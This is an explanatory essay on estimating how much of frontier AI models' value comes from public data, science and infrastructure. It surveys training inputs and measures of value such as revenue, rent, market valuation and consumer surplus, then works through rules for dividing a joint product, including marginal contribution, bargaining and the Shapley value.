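# How much of the value of frontier AI models comes from public data, science and infrastructure, and how to estimate it

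## What goes into a frontier model, and which parts are public

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Private companies train nearly all of them, at very high cost, and sell access to them. The models also depend on public inputs, which are data, research or infrastructure that the public paid for or that people made and left open to all. Examples include web pages, government-funded papers and electricity grids. Economists, computer scientists and, more recently, legislators have been asking how much of the models' value comes from these inputs.

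The political argument is that AI rests on knowledge humanity built up together, so the public should share in what AI earns. US senator Bernie Sanders wrote in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, "When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth." He has since introduced a bill to move half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. UPI reported in June 2026 that President Trump had also discussed a public stake. According to Patrick Schena (2026) in Fortune, about seven in ten Americans surveyed that month backed transferring half the companies' stock.

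The slogan combines a factual claim with a claim about what is owed. The factual claim is that public inputs account for a good part of the models' value. Testing it means estimating that value in money, listing everything that went into the models, identifying which inputs are public and in what sense, and working out how much of the value is due to the public ones. The second claim is that supplying an input earns a share of the proceeds. That needs an argument in addition to the numbers, because a person can accept every figure and still deny that anyone owes the public anything.

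### How a model is made

Building a frontier model starts with collecting text. OpenAI and Anthropic both run crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages automatically, and both add material from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and private datasets from other firms. This is public because the European Union's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. A token is a word or a piece of one, averaging roughly three-quarters of a word in English, so this is more than 7 trillion words. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, gives the same range. It is the highest range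 on the form and has no upper limit, so either total could be 11 trillion or 100 trillion tokens.

Pretraining comes next. The model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula containing billions of adjustable numbers, or weights. Training software runs text through the network, which computes at each position a probability for every token that might follow. The software then checks those probabilities against the token that did follow. The measure of error is an average over the whole text:

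L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens, xᵢ is the token at position i, and p is the probability the network gave that token based on the tokens before it. For example, a probability of 0.5 for the right token produces an error of 0.69 at that position, and a probability of 0.01 produces an error of 4.6. After each batch of text, the software adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L. Nobody enters grammar or chemistry by hand, so whatever the network can do with either at this stage comes from regularities in the text. *Public AI*, a white paper by Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, describes how performance improves predictably with more data, weights and computing, a pattern that has driven the industry's spending.

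A pretrained network continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers use post-training to turn it into a product. Paid workers write example answers, and other paid workers compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers can then train a second network to predict those choices and use it to score millions of new answers. For code and mathematics, a program can run tests or check the result without human help. In reinforcement learning, the training software raises the probability of whatever scored well. OpenAI reports that it and its vendors worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real knowledge work, and Anthropic names crowd workers among the people who supply its training data.

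Both companies also train on synthetic data, meaning text that other models produced. OpenAI lists three of its earlier models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, as sources for GPT-6 Astra. The earlier models learned from web text, so some of what the public wrote enters the new model a second time, indirectly. A simple count of tokens by source would miss this contribution, and on a company's books the synthetic text is its own private product.

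The company then has to serve the model to users, which costs money every time because the chips must run the network again for each token of each answer. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) argues that even when anyone can download a model's weights, they are "inert" for nearly everyone without computing power, engineering and further training. Serving also produces new data, an input that the public supplies as customers. OpenAI trains on conversations with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless users opt out, and Anthropic trains on chats and coding sessions where users allow it.

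### The six inputs

Text is the most public input to a frontier model and the one with the vaguest records. OpenAI says the main kinds of site it crawled were academic, research and patent repositories, legal and government resources, document-sharing services, community sites and regional portals. Anthropic lists technical documentation, open-source software, reference sites, mathematics sites and physical texts that it acquired. Neither company gives proportions, so outsiders cannot tell whether government documents make up one per cent of the total or twenty.

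The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries for transparency and usefulness. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative, gets an A and an A+, so a fuller account is possible. AIAL also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it could not find one.

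Algorithms are the methods and software that turn text into weights. Much of this is public. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Tan and colleagues point to free software such as PyTorch, which Meta released, and NumPy, a library for numerical computing. The companies keep most of their later refinements private, particularly in post-training.

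Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses were about 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 ($8.9 billion against $16.3 billion), according to figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). BLOOM, an openly released language model, was trained on a French state supercomputer, but the leading commercial models run on private hardware.

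That hardware runs largely on power from shared grids. The International Energy Agency found that data centres' electricity demand rose 17 per cent in 2025, while total demand rose 3 per cent (cited in Daly 2026, *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*).

Engineers are harder to classify as a public or private input. Many trained at public universities or on government-funded doctoral grants, so a company that hires them benefits from that public investment. The company pays the engineers for their skills, and the public gets back income tax and whatever the engineers publish.

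The last input is capital, which pays for the others before any customer does, and its owners can lose it. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion of cash, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, while the figure in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) is lower. Both figures are more than thirty times the company's revenue for the first half of 2026, so most of the money at risk depends on models that do not exist yet.

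### Four senses of "public"

People call these inputs public in at least four senses, and often switch between them. An input can be public because taxes paid for it, like a paper on research funded by a government grant, or because a government made it, like a statute or a census table. It can also be public because anyone may read it without paying, like a newspaper's free pages, or because many people made it together, like Wikipedia.

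Few inputs are public in all four ways. The table sets out four that do come up in this debate.

| | Paid for by taxes | Made by government | Free for anyone to read or use | Made jointly by many people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Barely; donors pay | No | Yes, and free to reuse | Yes, by volunteers |
| A commercial news site | No | No | Often to read, rarely to reuse | No, by a paid staff |
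| A grant-funded paper | Yes, for the research | Only if the authors work at a state laboratory | Sometimes; some journals charge | By a team, usually small |
| A tax-exempt data centre | In part, through tax not collected | No | No | No |

The first column has no clear boundary. When a US state waives sales tax on a data centre's equipment, other taxpayers pay more or get fewer public services. The US also gives up tax revenue when donors deduct gifts to the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, so anyone who counts the exemption as a public contribution should also count the deduction, even though it is far smaller.

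The result depends a good deal on what "public" means. If it means paid for by taxes, the data centre counts and almost none of Wikipedia does, although Tan and colleagues describe Wikipedia and its sister projects as long central to training data. If it means open to all, Wikipedia counts and the data centre does not. PyTorch is also hard to classify, because a company made it and gave it away. Sieker and colleagues place it on the lowest of the six rungs in their "gradient of publicness", because a private firm keeps control. They reserve the top rung for systems such as Spain's Alia, which has public data, public computers and a public model. Their gradient ranks AI systems by how openly they run and who governs them, but as an input to somebody else's model, PyTorch is about as open as software gets.

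Open web text, which anyone can read online without paying, is mostly still under copyright. There is much less openly licensed text, which is in the public domain or has been released by its authors for reuse. Sanders conflates the two, calling the training data a public resource and also saying that the companies have essentially stolen it from writers, artists and journalists. Compensation should go to the writers if the text belongs to them, but to everyone, including people who never posted anything online, if it is a common inheritance.

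Economists use "public good" more narrowly, for something that one person's use does not diminish and that nobody can be excluded from using. Open web text comes close, since crawling a page leaves it available to other readers. A tax exemption is not a public good, because a dollar waived for one data centre is no longer available for anything else.

### Why no share can be read off

Even a complete inventory of inputs, with agreement on which are public, would not show how much of the value each input accounts for, because the inputs are useful only together. Suppose a model is worth 100 and would be worth 0 without any one of text, chips, algorithms or power. An input's marginal contribution is the value lost when it is removed and the others stay, so each of the four contributes 100, and the contributions add up to 400. Removing only one per cent of the text, however, might cause a loss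 too small to detect, which would make text look worthless. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures the value of having any text at all, and the second measures the value of having slightly more. Companies' accounts don't provide the shares either, since they record what each input cost, and open web text cost little more than the crawling. Tan and colleagues describe a similar mixture in finished models, which they compare to a library of free books so large that readers must hire a guide. The reader's gain has no natural split between the books and the guide.

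An estimate therefore has to start by choosing which value to divide, because a company's revenue, its profit and the benefit to its users are very different sums. It also needs a rule for dividing a joint product, since the rule determines what to measure. Each input then needs its own method. For text, researchers can trace the influence of particular documents inside a trained model, remove a body of text and retrain, estimate what an equally useful substitute would cost, or look at what buyers pay. For publicly funded science, they can trace discoveries back to the grants that supported them. For infrastructure and public datasets, they need prices, including prices for things the public gave away. They then have to combine the results without counting anything twice and check the total against independent evidence. Whether a contribution of that size gives the public a claim is a moral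 and legal question. If it does, grant terms, levies and public funds are ways to collect.

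## Deciding which value is to be divided

People who want to divide the value of AI use at least six measures of it. Revenue is what customers pay. Accounting profit is revenue minus the costs a company books in the same period. Rent is income above what it takes to keep an input, including capital at risk, in its present use. Market valuation is the price investors put on the whole company. Consumer surplus is the most users would pay minus what they do pay. Total social value combines the gains to users and companies with the effects, good and bad, on everyone else.

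### Revenue and profit

Revenue is the easiest of these to observe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, put OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter at $10 billion. These figures show how much people will pay for the models, but much of the money then goes to suppliers. A dollar that a customer pays Anthropic can become a cloud company's revenue when Anthropic rents computers, and then Nvidia's revenue when the cloud company buys chips. Adding the three companies' revenues would count that dollar three times.

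Even the two laboratories' revenue figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Annualised revenue, which scales up a recent short period to a full year, is even less reliable. Landymore (2026) noted in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI reported an annualised figure of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before.

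Accounting profit already subtracts suppliers' bills, and tax authorities already audit it. For a young company, though, the amount depends heavily on which profit figure one uses. Nolan reported that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Excluding stock-based pay and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, it had a profit margin of 15 per cent, or roughly $2.5 billion. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because its convertible notes (debt that holders can swap for shares) had risen in value. Investors thought the company was worth more, which increased what it owed the noteholders, and it had to record the increase as a loss. A scheme that shared out net profit would therefore have had less to share because the company had become more valuable.

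OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. This figure excludes stock-based pay, which came to $2.6 billion according to the Chinese financial site 金融界, in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. Including it brings the loss to about $13.5 billion. Stock pay uses no cash, but it is a real cost because existing owners give up part of the company to pay staff. Timing also distorts the loss, because US accounting rules treat most research spending as a cost of the period in which it happens, even if the resulting model earns money for years.

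### Rent, and who collects it

Profit includes the ordinary return that investors could have earned elsewhere. Rent leaves it out:

rent = revenue − operating costs − r × K

Here K is the capital invested and r is the return investors need, given the risk. Suppose a company has revenue of $100 billion, operating costs of $70 billion and capital of $200 billion. Its profit is $30 billion and, if investors need a 10 per cent return, its rent is $10 billion. Economists like rent as a base for sharing because a government can in principle take part of the $10 billion without driving investors away. If it took $25 billion, investors would be left with less than they could earn elsewhere and would make their next investment there.

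Rent is hard to estimate because nobody reports it and any estimate depends on how risky the investment was at the start. Suppose, again as an invented case, that investors who need a 10 per cent return put $10 billion into each of ten laboratories. Nine fail, and the tenth returns $110 billion a year later. The investors as a group have earned the 10 per cent they needed on their $100 billion, so they have made no rent, although the winner taken alone appears to have made an enormous one. If they had expected a government to take most of the winner's gain, they would not have funded any of the ten. An estimate of rent in AI therefore has to include the losses of the laboratories that failed and the risk that others will.

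Rent also tends to go to whoever owns the scarcest input, which in late 2026 was often computing power. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), Nvidia had net income of $65.3 billion in the quarter to 25 October on revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93 per cent of which came from data centres. Its gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct cost of the products, was 74.8 per cent. Some of that margin pays for research and a normal return on capital, so not all of it is rent. Still, Nvidia's net income was 56 per cent of its revenue, while OpenAI's losses exceeded its revenue.

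Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on computing bought under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals. This extra cost is income to the firms that supply the computing. An estimate based only on the laboratories' accounts would miss that income, even though the laboratories' demand, and so the public inputs behind their models, helped create it. Cloud companies report AI alongside their other businesses, so it is harder to see how much of the income they keep.

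### Why a loss-making laboratory can be worth a trillion dollars

The price of a company depends on what investors expect it to earn:

V = Σ E[Cₜ] / (1 + r)ᵗ

V is the value today, E[Cₜ] is the cash the company is expected to produce for its owners in year t, and r is the return they require. Consider a hypothetical laboratory that loses $10 billion a year for three years and then earns $50 billion a year for ten. At a required return of 10 per cent, it is worth about $206 billion today, despite the early losses. If investors think the profits have only a 50 per cent chance of arriving, its value drops to about $91 billion.

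A company that investors expected to earn only the normal return would be worth roughly the capital they had put in. Any value above that is expected rent. Anthropic raised $141 billion before it listed its shares. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its listing on 19 November, or about $81 billion more. By the end of the day the market valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, so well over four-fifths of its value was expected rent. If its profit never grew, Anthropic would have to earn $175 billion a year indefinitely, starting now, to give investors a 10 per cent return at that price, which is more than two and a half times its current annual rate of revenue.

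OpenAI, which lost more, was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

Valuation matters politically because, as Zuckerman (2026) pointed out in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, companies would pay the levy in Sanders's bill with shares. Shares would give the public a claim on future rent before the companies make a profit, but would also expose it to losses if the forecast of that rent is wrong. That forecast can change within hours. Anthropic was worth $2.01 trillion just before noon on its first day of trading and $1.75 trillion at the close. A ten per cent stake therefore lost $26 billion in an afternoon, more than the company's revenue for the previous quarter.

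### What users gain

None of these measures captures the gain to someone who uses a free chatbot every day. Since most people pay little or nothing, the benefit barely shows up in company accounts or gross domestic product. To estimate it in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) ran an online choice experiment in March 2026 with 2,000 American adults who use AI, of whom 1,908 remained after data cleaning. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for one randomly chosen amount: $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500.

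The researchers then fitted a curve for the probability that a person accepts an offer of p dollars:

Pr(accept) = Λ(α + β ln p)

Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and the answers determine α and β. The median valuation is the offer that half of users would accept, exp(−α/β), which came to about $11 a month. The mean is the area under the curve showing the share of users who would refuse each offer from $0 to $500, which came to $124.50 a month. Multiplying the mean by 115.33 million users and twelve months gives $172.3 billion a year.

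The median user would give up AI for a month for about the price of a lunch, so most of the total comes from a minority who value it highly. About 12 per cent of users refused even $500. Counting each of them at exactly $500 contributes $60 to the mean, nearly half of it. The total depends on where this cap is set. The published mean and median imply a curve on which the share of users who refuse falls so slowly as the offer rises that, with no cap, the mean would be infinite. With a cap of $1,000, the same curve would give a total of about $280 billion.

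Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard their cap as conservative, and note that giving up AI for a year might be more than twelve times as bad for people as giving it up for a month. But the estimate could also be too high, because the survey involved no real payments and people can overstate how much money they would turn down. The result is best read as a rough figure in the low hundreds of billions.

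A newer survey, from July 2026, puts the total at $183 billion, up 58 per cent in a year (Nguyen, *What is generative AI worth?*). All the growth since March came from additional users, while the average valuation fell slightly.

The figure covers every AI tool at once. People who lost only Claude could switch to ChatGPT, and people who lost every frontier model could still use an older one. The surplus from frontier models alone must therefore be smaller, and the survey question doesn't measure it separately.

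### How much innovators keep

Economists have long found that most of the gain from new technology goes to people other than its inventors. The best-known estimate comes from William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of his work by the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts innovators' share of the total surplus in American business after the Second World War at about 2.2 per cent. He counted only rent, meaning profits above the normal return on investment and risk. Innovators kept about 7 per cent of the gain in the first year, and their rent then shrank by 20 per cent a year as rivals copied them or found something better. After ten years they kept less than 1 per cent, while everyone else still benefited. Discounting both the rent and the total gain at about 9 per cent a year gives the 2.2 per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the same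 work but give the share as around 3 per cent.

Nordhaus also used the estimate to test whether a stock market boom was justified. The value of computer, software and telecommunications companies rose by nearly $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. He calculated that this rise would make sense if the companies could keep 90 per cent of the gains from much faster productivity growth. At the historical rate of capture, they could expect only about $400 billion.

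Early figures for AI fit the pattern. Collis and Brynjolfsson first estimated that AI produced $97 billion of consumer surplus in the United States in 2024, against roughly $7 billion of revenue, in a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Collis's slides put the consumers' share of the gains at about 93 per cent. That share is now out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in a single quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $108 billion, while the surplus estimate has risen to $183 billion. Those figures would cut the consumers' share to about 63 per cent. The comparison is crude, because the revenue is worldwide and comes largely from businesses, while the surplus covers only American individuals. Revenue also overstates the companies' gains because it doesn't subtract their costs, and OpenAI made a loss after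 costs.

It is uncertain whether AI companies will end up with a share as small as 2 per cent. Competition is pushing their share down. Lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, and OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively. But few companies can afford to train a frontier model, which could help them keep more, and Nvidia's margins show that at least one supplier is keeping a great deal. Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century and a whole economy, and the share varies by industry. Weather forecasters keep almost none of the value they create, while drug companies with strong patents can keep a large part of it.

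### A return already paid, unevenly

If public inputs accounted for ten per cent of the value, an invented figure, the sum due to them would depend almost entirely on the measure of value.

| Measure, late 2026 | Amount | Ten per cent of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter | $17 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Anthropic's operating result, third quarter | −$567 million | Nothing |
| Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, third quarter | about $2.5 billion | about $250 million |
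| Nvidia's net income, quarter to 25 October | $65.3 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Anthropic's market value, 19 November | about $1.75 trillion | $175 billion, once |
| US consumer surplus from generative AI, a year | $183 billion | $18 billion a year |

Total social value is missing from the table because nobody has a good figure for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their estimate leaves out producers' gains and side effects such as digital addiction, lost expertise and changes in the pace of scientific discovery. Total social value is still the right measure of how much good the public's text, research and infrastructure did. Rent is the better measure of how much a government could collect, because the consumer surplus went to users. A levy of $18 billion a year on that surplus would charge companies for money they never received.

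If most of the value reaches users, the public has already had part of its return, in the form of cheap or free tools. But that return depends on how much each person uses them. Regular users' median valuation was $36.90 a month higher than that of infrequent users, and the March estimate was based on the assumption that 44 per cent of American adults under 65 did not use the tools at all. A programmer who never posted anything online may gain hundreds of dollars a month, while a retired nurse who spent years answering questions on a health forum gains nothing directly if she does not use chatbots. Her contribution would not appear in the survey or in any company's accounts.

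## Choosing a rule for dividing a joint product

An analyst who has settled on a value to divide still needs a rule for dividing it, because the inputs produced it together. Economists can credit each input with what it adds at the margin, what it cost, what it would sell for in a market, or what its owner could bargain for. They can also use the Shapley value, which averages an input's marginal contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added.

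An invented example shows how much the rules differ. A firm builds a model from public data and public science, which produce nothing without the firm. The firm could make a product worth 5 alone, 20 with only the data, 40 with only the science, and 100 with both. Only the 100 would appear in a company's accounts, because the other products were never built, so a real estimate would have to infer their values indirectly.

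### Marginal contribution

Paying for what an input adds is useful for some decisions. A government deciding whether to keep funding the data needs to know how much value would be lost without it. Here the data's marginal contribution is 60, because the product's value would drop from 100 to 40. The science contributes 80 and the firm 100, so the three contributions sum to 240, but there is only 100 to share. Part of the excess comes from counting the same value twice. Removing the data and the science together would lower the value by 95, yet their separate contributions add up to 140, because 45 of the value exists only when both are present and each gets full credit for it.

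Paying by marginal contribution is an old principle in economics, as Hart (1990) notes in *Advances in Value Theory*, a survey of this branch of game theory, but applying it directly leads to payments that are infeasible or inefficient. There is one important case in which the payments do add up. It concerns the marginal product, which is what one more unit of an input adds, such as one more worker. Suppose output Y depends on labour L and machines K, and that doubling both doubles output. Economists call this constant returns to scale:

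G(λL, λK) = λ G(L, K)

Differentiating both sides with respect to λ and then setting λ to 1 gives a result known as Euler's theorem:

L × ∂G/∂L + K × ∂G/∂K = Y

The left side is the total paid out if every worker and every machine earns its marginal product, and the right side is total output. For example, if Y = √(LK), then L = 25 workers and K = 100 machines produce 50 units. An extra worker adds about 1 unit and an extra machine about 0.25, so the workers earn 25 in total and the machines earn 25, which together use up all the output.

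The usual argument for constant returns is that a firm can double its output by building an identical factory next door. Romer (1990) pointed out in *Endogenous Technological Change* that the second factory needs its own workers and machines but can use the same design. A design is nonrival, meaning that one firm's use of it doesn't limit anyone else's. In his example, a maker of disk drives doubles its output by doubling its factory and workforce. If it had also doubled the engineering hours spent on the design, and each drive held 50% more as a result, the total storage it produced would have tripled. Doubling the ideas along with everything else therefore more than doubles output.

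Paying workers and machines their marginal products already uses up all the output, so any payment for ideas takes the total above what the factory produces. Suppose the invented factory's output is Y = A√(LK), where A is an index of ideas. When A is 2, output is 100. Workers earn 50 and machines 50, but paying ideas their marginal product would take another 100, bringing total payments to 200. Romer concluded that a firm paying every input this way "would suffer losses". Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of Romer's Nobel-winning work, points out that if ideas are to earn anything, at least one other input must get less than its marginal product.

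Web text and published science are nonrival in the same way, so a laboratory that doubles its chips to serve twice as many users does not need more of either. The finished weights are nonrival too, so a company that charged only the cost of chips and power for its answers would never recover the cost of training. It has to charge more, and any payment for ideas, public or private, comes out of that margin. In the growth models that Romer was criticising, technology is a public input that every firm uses freely and that earns nothing, much as AI companies use the open web. Technology is also the source of growth in those models, so a payment of zero is weak evidence that an input contributed little.

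### Cost shares and market prices

Cost shares always total 100 per cent, so dividing by cost avoids the adding-up problem, and the cost figures come from records. Under competition and constant returns, cost shares also equal the shares that marginal products would give, which is why statisticians use them in growth accounting. The method fails for inputs the firm got free. If the firm in the example spent 30 and paid nothing for data or science, it gets credit for the whole 100.

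Counting the public's own spending is fairer but requires more judgement. If the data cost the public 5 and the science 15, the shares are 60 for the firm, 10 for the data and 30 for the science. This rule would give a wasteful research programme a larger share than an efficient one, and somebody would have to estimate a wage for volunteers' unpaid hours. The same science may also have served medicine and weather forecasting, so somebody has to decide how much of its cost to assign to AI.

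Market prices come from actual deals, so using them requires no guesses about products that nobody built. However, a price reflects how scarce an input is, and an essential input can be plentiful. Lloyd Shapley, the mathematician who devised the Shapley value, showed this with an example in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967). Some people own a right-hand glove and others a left-hand one. A pair sells for $1 and an odd glove is worthless. With eight right gloves and seven left ones, one right glove always goes unmatched, so competition pushes the price of a right glove to zero. The owners of left gloves collect the whole dollar, even though every pair needs a right glove. The Shapley value gives about 34 cents to each owner of a right glove and 61 cents to each owner of a left one.

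Much web text resembles the right gloves, because many pages cover the same subject and a laboratory has little reason to pay for any one of them. Shapley also noted that the owners of right gloves could become the scarce side by withdrawing two from the market. Website owners who blocked crawlers together would be trying something similar.

### Bargaining

Under a bargaining rule, each side gets what it could have had without a deal, plus part of what the deal adds. Suppose one public body negotiated for both the data and the science. Without a deal the firm has 5 and the public has nothing, so a deal adds 95. The standard solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed, splits the 95 equally when both sides can pay each other in money. The firm gets 52.5 and the public gets 47.5.

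This rule is a reasonable guess at what two parties would settle for if either could walk away, but the answer depends on when they negotiate. A firm that has already crawled the pages and read the papers can make a product worth 100 without a deal, so the public gains nothing by negotiating, except perhaps over future text. The rule favors those who can withhold their contribution, and people give up that power when they publish openly. It is therefore a poor measure of past contributions, but it is useful to a public body about to sign a new contract.

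Requiring only that a division be stable hardly narrows the choice. Game theorists call each input, or whoever supplies it, a player, and they call the set of stable divisions the core. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano 2007) describes the core as the set of payments that no group of players could improve on by leaving and working on its own. In the example, the core includes both a division in which the firm takes everything and one in which the firm takes 5 and the public takes 95.

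### The Shapley value

Shapley's 1967 paper defines the value by imagining that the players arrive in random order, with every order equally likely. Each player gets whatever its arrival adds, and its Shapley value is the average over all the orders. Three players can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Firm adds | Data add | Science adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, data, science | 5 | 15 | 80 |
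| Firm, science, data | 5 | 60 | 35 |
| Data, firm, science | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Data, science, firm | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Science, firm, data | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Science, data, firm | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **45** | **22.5** | **32.5** |

Every row adds up to 100, so the averages do too. The general formula for player i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

Here n is the number of players, T is any group that leaves out player i, |T| is its size, and v(T) is the value the group can produce by itself. The sum runs over all such groups. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of T arrive before player i. The data arrive first in one-third of the orders and add 0, follow only the firm in one-sixth and add 15, follow only the science in one-sixth and add 0, and arrive last in one-third and add 60. Their average contribution is 2.5 + 20 = 22.5.

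Grouping the 100 by the inputs each part needs, then splitting each part equally among those inputs, gives the same figures. The firm can make 5 alone. Another 15 needs the firm and the data, 35 needs the firm and the science, and the remaining 45 needs all three. The firm's share is therefore 5 + 7.5 + 17.5 + 15 = 45. So the Shapley value rests on the judgement that inputs jointly necessary for some part of the value should share that part equally.

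The main argument for the rule is that Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule meets four conditions, or axioms. Serrano sets them out:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to the whole value.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every group get the same payment.
- Dummy player: a player that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: dividing two products separately and adding the results gives the same payments as dividing the two together.

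Anyone who accepts the conditions has to accept the result, so any dispute has to be about the conditions. Serrano thinks additivity has the least moral content, and describes it as a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple. It would still be convenient for an AI company, since an analyst could divide the income from coding tools and from chatbots separately. But the rule doesn't depend on additivity. The economist H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that additivity and the dummy condition can both be replaced by a requirement that a player's payment depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. Combined with efficiency and symmetry, this requirement again leaves only the Shapley value.

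Symmetry is the condition that matters most for AI, and the easiest to dispute. It would give equal payments to an archive compiled in a week and a company that risked $100 billion if neither could produce anything without the other. Critics who think risk or effort deserves extra reward will reject the rule for this reason, whatever its other merits.

The Shapley value can also arise from bargaining. Serrano describes a procedure that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 1996, in which a randomly chosen player proposes a division that takes effect only if all the others accept it. If anyone refuses, the proposer may have to leave with nothing, taking its resources with it. When players don't base their moves on earlier rounds, their expected payments equal their Shapley values. But the procedure requires each player to be able to withdraw its resources, and people who have published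 text for everyone cannot easily do that.

Averaging helps with the puzzle that training text looks worthless when a little of it is removed and indispensable when all of it is. In Shapley's 1967 paper, a landowner needs labourers to grow a crop. Suppose, with invented figures, that one labourer produces 60, two produce 84 and three produce 90. A competitive wage equals what the last labourer adds, so each of the three earns 6 and the landowner keeps 72. The landowner's Shapley value is the average of 0, 60, 84 and 90, which is 58.5, and the labourers share the remaining 31.5. If the labourers stand for three similar bodies of text, the wage measures what one text adds when the others are already there. The Shapley value also counts the cases in which that text is added early and contributes a lot.

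Computing the Shapley value for a real training set is much harder because the number of groups to evaluate grows exponentially with the number of players, as Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) note in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*. Researchers therefore have to approximate it.

### How the answer moves with the players

Even useful public data get a smaller share if the firm can replace them. Suppose the firm in the example could buy equally good data for 15. With the science but not the public data, it could then make 100 − 15 = 85, up from 40. Without the science, the purchase would raise the value from 5 to 20 and cost 15, leaving the firm no better off, so no other figure in the example changes. The public data now add 15 whenever the firm arrives before them, which is half the time, so their share falls from 22.5 to 7.5. The firm gets 52.5 and the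 science 40.

The data still do the same job in the model, but the firm now saves less by getting them free, so their Shapley value falls to half the price of the substitute. The lower figure makes sense as an estimate of what free data are worth to AI companies, but it would mislead as a description of what the model learned from.

The firm may be replaceable too. If a second firm could do everything the first does, and two firms together produce no more than one, the public share rises from 55 to about 71 and the two firms split the remaining 29. Several companies build frontier models from much the same public text and science, so an estimate that treats one firm as indispensable favours the firm. Treating the industry as a single player brings the public share back to 55, but that choice needs justification when the companies compete.

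Merging the public inputs also changes the result. If one player holds both the data and the science, the 45 that needed three players now needs two, so the firm gets half of it instead of a third. The public share falls from 55 to 47.5, the same as in the two-party negotiation. *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* (Segal 2003) shows that, in general, whether two players gain by merging depends on how the other players affect the extra value the two create together. In the example, the data and the science create no extra value together without the firm and 45 with it, so merging reduces their combined share.

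Under the Shapley value, owners of close substitutes gain by merging. If a firm can produce nothing without at least one of two interchangeable archives, each archive's owner gets a sixth of the value and the firm gets two-thirds. A single owner of both archives would get half. Owners of similar websites would therefore get more as one player, while combining text with science would reduce the public's share.

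A group can lose by negotiating together, a result called the Harsanyi paradox. *The Harsanyi paradox and the “right to talk” in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2012) proposes weighting a merged group by its size, so that its members keep their separate chances to make proposals. The paradox then disappears in games, like the example, where a player adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. With a weight of two against the firm's one, the public gets two-thirds of the 95 that needs both sides, or about 63. But this method still requires a count of the group's members, and that count is in dispute.

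The number of players affects Shapley shares most when every input is indispensable. A firm and one public player get half each. If the public contribution is split into data and science, both indispensable, the public gets two-thirds. With nine indispensable public players, it gets nine-tenths. Burnat and Davidson (2026) show in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* that when one of n indispensable players splits into k, its combined share grows by a factor of nk/(n + k − 1), which is 4/3 when n and k are both 2. They also prove that no payment rule can give every reported player its exact Shapley value and stop a data seller from gaining by registering under several names.

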